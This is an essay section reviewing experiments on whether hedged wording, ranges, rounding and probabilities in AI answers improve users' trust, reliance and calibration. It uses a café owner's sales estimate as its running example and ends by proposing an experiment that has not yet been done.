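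A rating of uncertainty doesn't show whether readers understood the range. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 people read that UK unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some versions gave a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Because that range includes 3.8%, readers who took it seriously should have wondered whether unemployment had risen at all. Those who saw the range rated the 3.9% figure slightly more uncertain (3.56 versus 3.31) and trusted it just as much. Participants weren't asked whether they still believed unemployment had risen.

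The format of a range may also affect trust. In one experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" had no clear effect on trust in the number, but adding "(±99,000)", which means the same, lowered trust by about half a point, as did giving the range without the central figure. The plus-or-minus form did not have this effect in the experiment on migration, so this is weak evidence for giving a central figure and both ends, as in the café program's sentence.

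These experiments measured how much readers trusted figures and how uncertain they thought the figures were. Most of the figures came from official statisticians, whom the BBC's readers already rated 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness. The results would apply to chatbots only if users trusted them about as much. Even then, a range that preserves trust is useful only if it is reliable, and models' stated ranges miss the true value too often.

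### Percentages instead of words

The usual objection to stating probabilities as numbers is that they make a guess look rigorous. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people online.

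Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and others that there was a 65% chance. The researchers found that percentages made people less ready to act and more interested in gathering information, the opposite of what an illusion of rigour should produce. On a seven-point scale, percentages lowered support for acting by 0.45 points among the online participants and by 0.81 among one group of 199 officials, who were also more willing to wait. In the main group of 208 officials, support was only 0.10 points lower, which could be chance.

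However, the two versions may not have described the same risks. One version of the raid said that harm to civilians was "unlikely", and the other gave it a 35% chance. But elsewhere the researchers cite a summary of earlier studies in which people typically take "unlikely" to mean 16%. By the same summary, the words "likely" and "very likely" implied about a 59% chance (0.69 × 0.85) of finding the hostages and returning them alive, while the percentages implied 52% (0.65 × 0.80). People who saw numbers were therefore probably judging a riskier plan, and their caution may have had nothing to do with how rigorous the numbers looked.

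This experiment measured decisions and compared percentages with words. It doesn't show whether "65.3%" would have impressed anyone more than "65%", which is the question for a model that prints too many digits. Participants also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and were based on incomplete information, and a chatbot may not give that warning.

The researchers' other experiment measured the accuracy of the people making the estimates. Participants judged how likely each of 35 statements about world affairs was to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare them fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values. Brier scores were worse for participants who used percentages than for those who used phrases, by 14% among officials and 11% among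 the online participants.

The cause was overconfidence. Estimates from officials who gave percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. The effect came mainly from the weakest participants, and there was no significant difference among those who scored better than the median.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. A person who reserves "almost certain" for near certainty might choose "very likely" to mean 95%, which the conversion would turn into a lower, safer number. When the researchers used the usual meanings of the phrases instead, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for the others.

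This experiment comes closer to calibration than the others, but it studied people who produce probabilities, and the café owner mainly reads them. It would apply if the owner read the model's answer and then had to put a percentage on the chance that the market is big enough for another café. Friedman and colleagues expect training to reduce the overconfidence, because an hour of it helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

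## Whether hedged answers from AI improve users' judgement

Some experiments with people who use AI advice measure how much they say they trust the AI. Others measure how much they rely on it, or test whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Hardly any measure whether users' confidence in their estimates of a quantity matches the accuracy of those estimates.

Researchers sometimes treat these outcomes as the same. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), which describes an experiment with 445 people, defines confidence calibration as a positive association between confidence and accuracy. Someone who is 99% sure of their right answers and 95% sure of their wrong ones would meet that definition but still be far too confident.

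A hedge can also make users rely less on an assistant without improving their calibration or their choice of which answers to follow. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A user gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, which is 20 percentage points too high, and follows 80 of them, chosen at random. Now the assistant starts every answer with "I'm not sure, but". The user's confidence drops to 40%, and they follow only 40 answers, again chosen at random. Their confidence is now 20 points too low, and about 60% of the answers they follow are right, as before. If the assistant had hedged only 40 answers, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones, then 50 of the 60 unhedged answers would be right, and the user could have followed just those.

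The same can happen with a quantity. Here researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how much of the distance from their own guess to the AI's figure a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first guess) / (AI's figure − first guess).

Suppose the café owner first guesses 100,000 cups, reads the chatbot's answer of "221,340" and settles on 200,000, give or take 40,000. The weight of advice is 0.82. If the chatbot hedges and the owner moves only to 150,000, again give or take 40,000, the weight falls to 0.41. The owner now relies on the chatbot half as much but is just as sure of the final estimate. If the true figure is 230,000, only the range given without the hedge includes it.

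### Precise figures and trust

*When do you trust AI?* (2021), by Kim, Giroux and Lee, reports five studies in which consumers trusted an AI's recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the accompanying figures were precise. The proposed explanation is that precision increases trust, which in turn increases acceptance.

Trusting the precise recommendations more was sensible if they were also better. If they weren't, people were responding to the formatting, and a chatbot that prints "221,340" gains trust it hasn't earned. The studies measured trust and acceptance, so they can't show whether people had a realistic idea of the margin of error.

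Precise figures may lose their advantage once people learn the true number. In *Disconfirming Expectations*, which wasn't about AI, Pena-Marin and Wu (2019) found that a wrong estimate damaged trust in its source less when it was imprecise. But the café owner may never find out how many cups the city buys.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier showed that people could tell little about a model's reliability from its ordinary explanations. They mostly erred by trusting it too much, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's internal confidence fairly evenly, which probably made the models less accurate than they would be on an ordinary mix. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM2 50%, so a participant who knew roughly how these models usually perform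 would have been too confident here.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models vary the wording of their answers and showed these to 179 other people. Each answer described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants again judged how likely each answer was to be right. Their confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models.

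The researchers balanced the wording styles across questions, so the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they then analysed only the ratings where this happened to be the case. For example, they kept a rating of an "I am not sure" answer only if the model's internal confidence in that answer was low. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations.

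This result is encouraging but almost guaranteed, because people's confidence follows the wording of an answer and the model's internal confidence predicts whether the answer is right. Matching the wording to the internal confidence should therefore improve people's judgements. No participant used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its internal confidence. Someone who did might learn to take the hedges more seriously, or might get used to them and stop noticing.

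Judging the model's answers better didn't help participants answer more accurately themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Their accuracy was no higher when only the ratings with matched wording were selected. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic judged the model no better than the rest. The café owner is in a better position, because someone who doubts an estimate of coffee sales can look for a survey or sign a shorter lease.

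Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the sentence about how sure the model was, which the researchers interpreted as moderate evidence of no effect. This could be a problem for the café program's full answer, which contains a range and the main reason for doubt. The extra sentence is meant to convey uncertainty, but some readers may trust the answer more just because it is longer. Nobody seems to have tested whether explaining why a number is unreliable has the same effect as explaining why an answer is right.

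### A hedge placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a larger experiment and registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw a fictional search engine's answers, four right and four wrong, which were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could use other sources.

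| Group | People | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer | Confidence in the AI's answer, 1 to 5 | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | | 4.22 |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 4.30 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 4.34 |

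First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") lowered agreement with the AI by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine. Impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that only first-person hedges work. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the drop was larger with impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person hedges (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

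The gain in accuracy was more than a general loss of trust. With a yes-or-no question, someone who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, and the AI was right half the time. So the share of right answers is

½ × (agreement when the AI is right) + ½ × (1 − agreement when the AI is wrong).

Without hedges, people agreed with about 95% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. With first-person hedges, the figures were about 98% and 52%. These rates are approximate because they are calculated from published percentages that come from a statistical model. Agreement fell for wrong answers but not for right ones, which fits the researchers' exploratory finding that the hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

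The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so participants must have learned which answers were wrong from another source. In the first-person group, people reported basing their answer on their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, and several wrote that the AI's expressed uncertainty had led them to search Google or follow the links it gave. A hedge can therefore improve decisions by making people check, even if it carries no information about whether the answer is right. It won't help when people have no way to check, as with an estimate of the city's daily coffee sales.

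Accuracy also rose about as much on unhedged answers as on hedged ones. In the first-person group, people got 75.7% of the questions right when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they were significantly less confident in their final answers after a hedge (4.26 against 4.42). On individual questions, random hedges therefore made people doubt answers that were no less likely to be right. This effect, which one would expect from a poorly calibrated model, is the opposite of user calibration.

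The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. People with no AI did at least as well as those with a hedging one (74.2% against 72.8%) and took about half a minute less per question, so the hedge mostly undid the harm of consulting an AI that was right no more than about half the time. If hedges cut agreement with wrong answers by 15 percentage points, they add about 7.5 points to accuracy when half of the AI's answers are wrong, but only 1.5 points when one in ten is. These gains would be smaller if hedges also led users to reject right answers.

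A pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, also suggests that hedging prompts people to check a chatbot's answers. When an answer began with "I'm not sure", people opened its source 70% of the time, compared with 30% without the hedge. After looking, they accepted 58% of answers whose source supported them and 16% of answers whose source was irrelevant. But the pilot had only six participants, and half of the chatbot's answers were right regardless of whether the source supported them, so rejecting an answer because its source was irrelevant wasn't always a good decision.

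How much uncertainty an AI expresses may matter, as well as whether it expresses any. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) compared low, medium and high levels of verbal uncertainty and found that medium uncertainty did best on every measure, regardless of how accurate the model was. This is useful to designers who want people to like an assistant, but it is worrying for calibration, because an accurate assistant ought to sound surer than an inaccurate one. If people respond best to the same moderate hedge from both, a company that tunes its chatbot to user ratings will end up with hedges that don't indicate how accurate it is. Participants did notice, in interviews or comments, that the wording suited some levels of accuracy better than others, so the ratings may not reflect everything they understood.

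### The same hedge in another language

Results from English speakers may not apply to speakers of other languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them 30 hard trivia questions in that language and 30 in English. For each question, participants saw only the start of the model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

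People relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more routine in Japanese, so a reader has less reason to take a hedge as a warning. The models also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's answers had weak wording.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of users relying on a wrong answer by multiplying the rate of reliance on confident answers by the share of confident answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or 7.5%, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or 11.7%, in Japanese. These figures apply only to confidently worded answers and don't account for how often the model gives them, which also differs between languages. They also combine reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from a different test.

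Discounting a hedge is a mistake only if the hedge signals lower accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, and wording made no significant difference to the accuracy of the two Llama models in the study. A Japanese reader who ignored those hedges would have lost very little information about accuracy. Since the participants never saw the answers, the experiment measures reliance and can't show which readers would have judged the answers better. It does show that developers can't assume people will read a translated "about" the way English speakers read the original.

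### Probabilities and explanations

If hedging words are ambiguous, an assistant could show its probabilities instead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other kinds of support in two experiments, with 20 people in each group. In one, students had to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. In the other, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each experiment. The researchers recorded how often people followed the AI when it was right, and how often they "recovered" when it was wrong by rejecting its answer and finding the correct one.

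| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, answer with AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, answer with AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

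On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 wrong answers, while people who saw explanations recovered from 13 of 80 (20 people per group, with four wrong answers each). The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.055), and there was no sign of a difference in overall accuracy between any of the kinds of support, including the bare answer. The probabilities also came from a small network trained on this type of puzzle, while the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

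On the LSAT questions the order reversed. Explanations gave the best results by a wide margin, and people who saw probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one may be a copying error, but a 24-point gap in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.) Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that a verbal argument suits a verbal task and that the probabilities were worse. The puzzle network often spread its probabilities over several answers, while ChatGPT-5, which supplied the LSAT answers, frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which gave readers little reason to doubt it.

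People also left some of the information unused. After the puzzle experiment, the researchers calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had taken the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. The figure is only a benchmark because nobody was assigned to work this way, but it is based on the same probabilities that the participants saw.

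A smaller study in the same paper shows why measuring confidence is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Twenty-seven students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

### Whether users notice unreliable signals

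Models' stated confidence is often wrong, so it would help if users noticed. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people worked with an AI whose stated confidence was too low, about right or too high. The groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in the confidence scores (p = 0.50) or in the AI's overall ability (p = 0.27). With 42 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a third of a point. Still, the average trust rating was 4.91 for scores that were too low and 5.11 for scores that were about right, so there was little sign that people could tell them apart.

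Users may adopt the AI's confidence as their own. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people made 120 decisions, and their confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's once they could see how confident it was. The shift lasted into later tasks that they did alone, and it didn't depend on how accurate they were. It was weaker when they were told immediately whether each decision was right. Someone who is right 60% of the time and adopts an AI's 80% confidence becomes worse calibrated, even if the AI is right 80% of the time. Similarly, a café owner who is given too narrow a range might become too certain of it.

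Feedback was also decisive in experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 tricky two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with one group, the wrong answer with another, and each answer half the time with a third. The fifth conversation showed how much the model still influenced participants.

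When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues found these two about equally persuasive, so they don't interpret the difference as a preference for bad advice. People started out trusting the model and lowered their trust only when they had evidence against it.

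The models were generally about as persuasive when arguing for something false as for something true, except with people who were already very confident in their own answer. In the last experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

The researchers didn't vary how uncertain the model sounded, so the experiments can't show whether a hedge would have protected anyone, though they do show what influences a hedge would have to overcome. A café owner asks about coffee sales because no count exists, and won't get a correction an hour later. The model's stated uncertainty may then be the owner's only evidence of its reliability, and the owner can't check that either.

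### Advice about quantities

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with right and wrong answers. When people estimate quantities, relying less on the AI often makes them less accurate. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes research in which people made numerical predictions with the help of an AI. Those who adjusted further towards its figure made smaller errors, and even partial adjustment helped. A hedge that made them stick to their own guess would have made their predictions worse. They were also more likely to follow the AI when the previous year's figure, which they could see, was close to its recommendation. An owner who has read that a similar city buys 210,000 cups might likewise accept "221,340" without questioning it.

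In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) report one of the experiments closest to the café problem. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices after seeing a description of each house and an AI's prediction. Some participants also got an explanation of how the prediction would change if the house were different. One version of the explanation gave single values, such as a specific number of extra square metres, and another gave ranges.

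People who saw the ranges made more accurate estimates than people who saw no explanation. In a later round, they also more often left the prediction to the AI, which was generally the better choice because people tended to make larger errors on their own. This second advantage disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Results didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, so the study doesn't establish that ranges work better than single values.

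More importantly, the ranges were for features of the house, such as floor area, and not for its price. Participants could learn which floor areas would push the prediction over a threshold, but not whether the AI was typically off by 5% or 50%. The study measured how accurate people's estimates were and how much they relied on the AI, but not whether they knew how far off their estimates might be.

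A study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, summarised by Kim and colleagues, also used house prices. Participants saw the uncertainty in an AI's valuation as a plot in which each dot stood for an equally likely value. The plots made people slow down and think more analytically. This is a promising effect of showing uncertainty about the number itself, but slower thinking doesn't guarantee that people will judge better how far off the valuation might be.

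### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how an AI's numerical estimate was rounded, or whether it came with "about" or a range, and then measured both the user's own estimate and their confidence in it. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments on how confident and elaborate language affects users, but their main outcome is trust, so they won't fill this gap.

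The case for rounding is therefore indirect. Experiments on readers show that people accept a round number as a fair description of a value somewhat above or below it. Experiments with AI advice show that people lower their confidence when a model's answer comes with a warning that it may be wrong. But there is no direct evidence that someone who sees "200,000" from a chatbot instead of "221,340" will expect a larger error, let alone one of the right size, as a well-calibrated user would.

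It wouldn't be difficult to test whether hedged answers improve users' judgement. Researchers could collect a few hundred of a model's estimates of quantities with known values, and show each participant some of them in one format: all the digits, rounded, rounded with "about", or with a corrected 90% range. Participants would then give their best estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Coverage and the interval score would measure their calibration. If participants also made a first guess before seeing the AI's figure, researchers could separately calculate the weight of advice.

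The design would need one more comparison, between a group that sees figures rounded more when the model's likely error is larger and a group that sees every figure with the same number of digits. If both groups gave equally good ranges, rounding would at most have made people more cautious in general, like the random hedges in the medical experiment. If the first group gave better ranges, they would have learned something from the digits.

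Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement in coverage from 50% to 60% would require nearly 400 people in each group if each person gave one range. Asking each person about ten quantities would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because someone who gives one range that is too narrow will probably give others that are too narrow.
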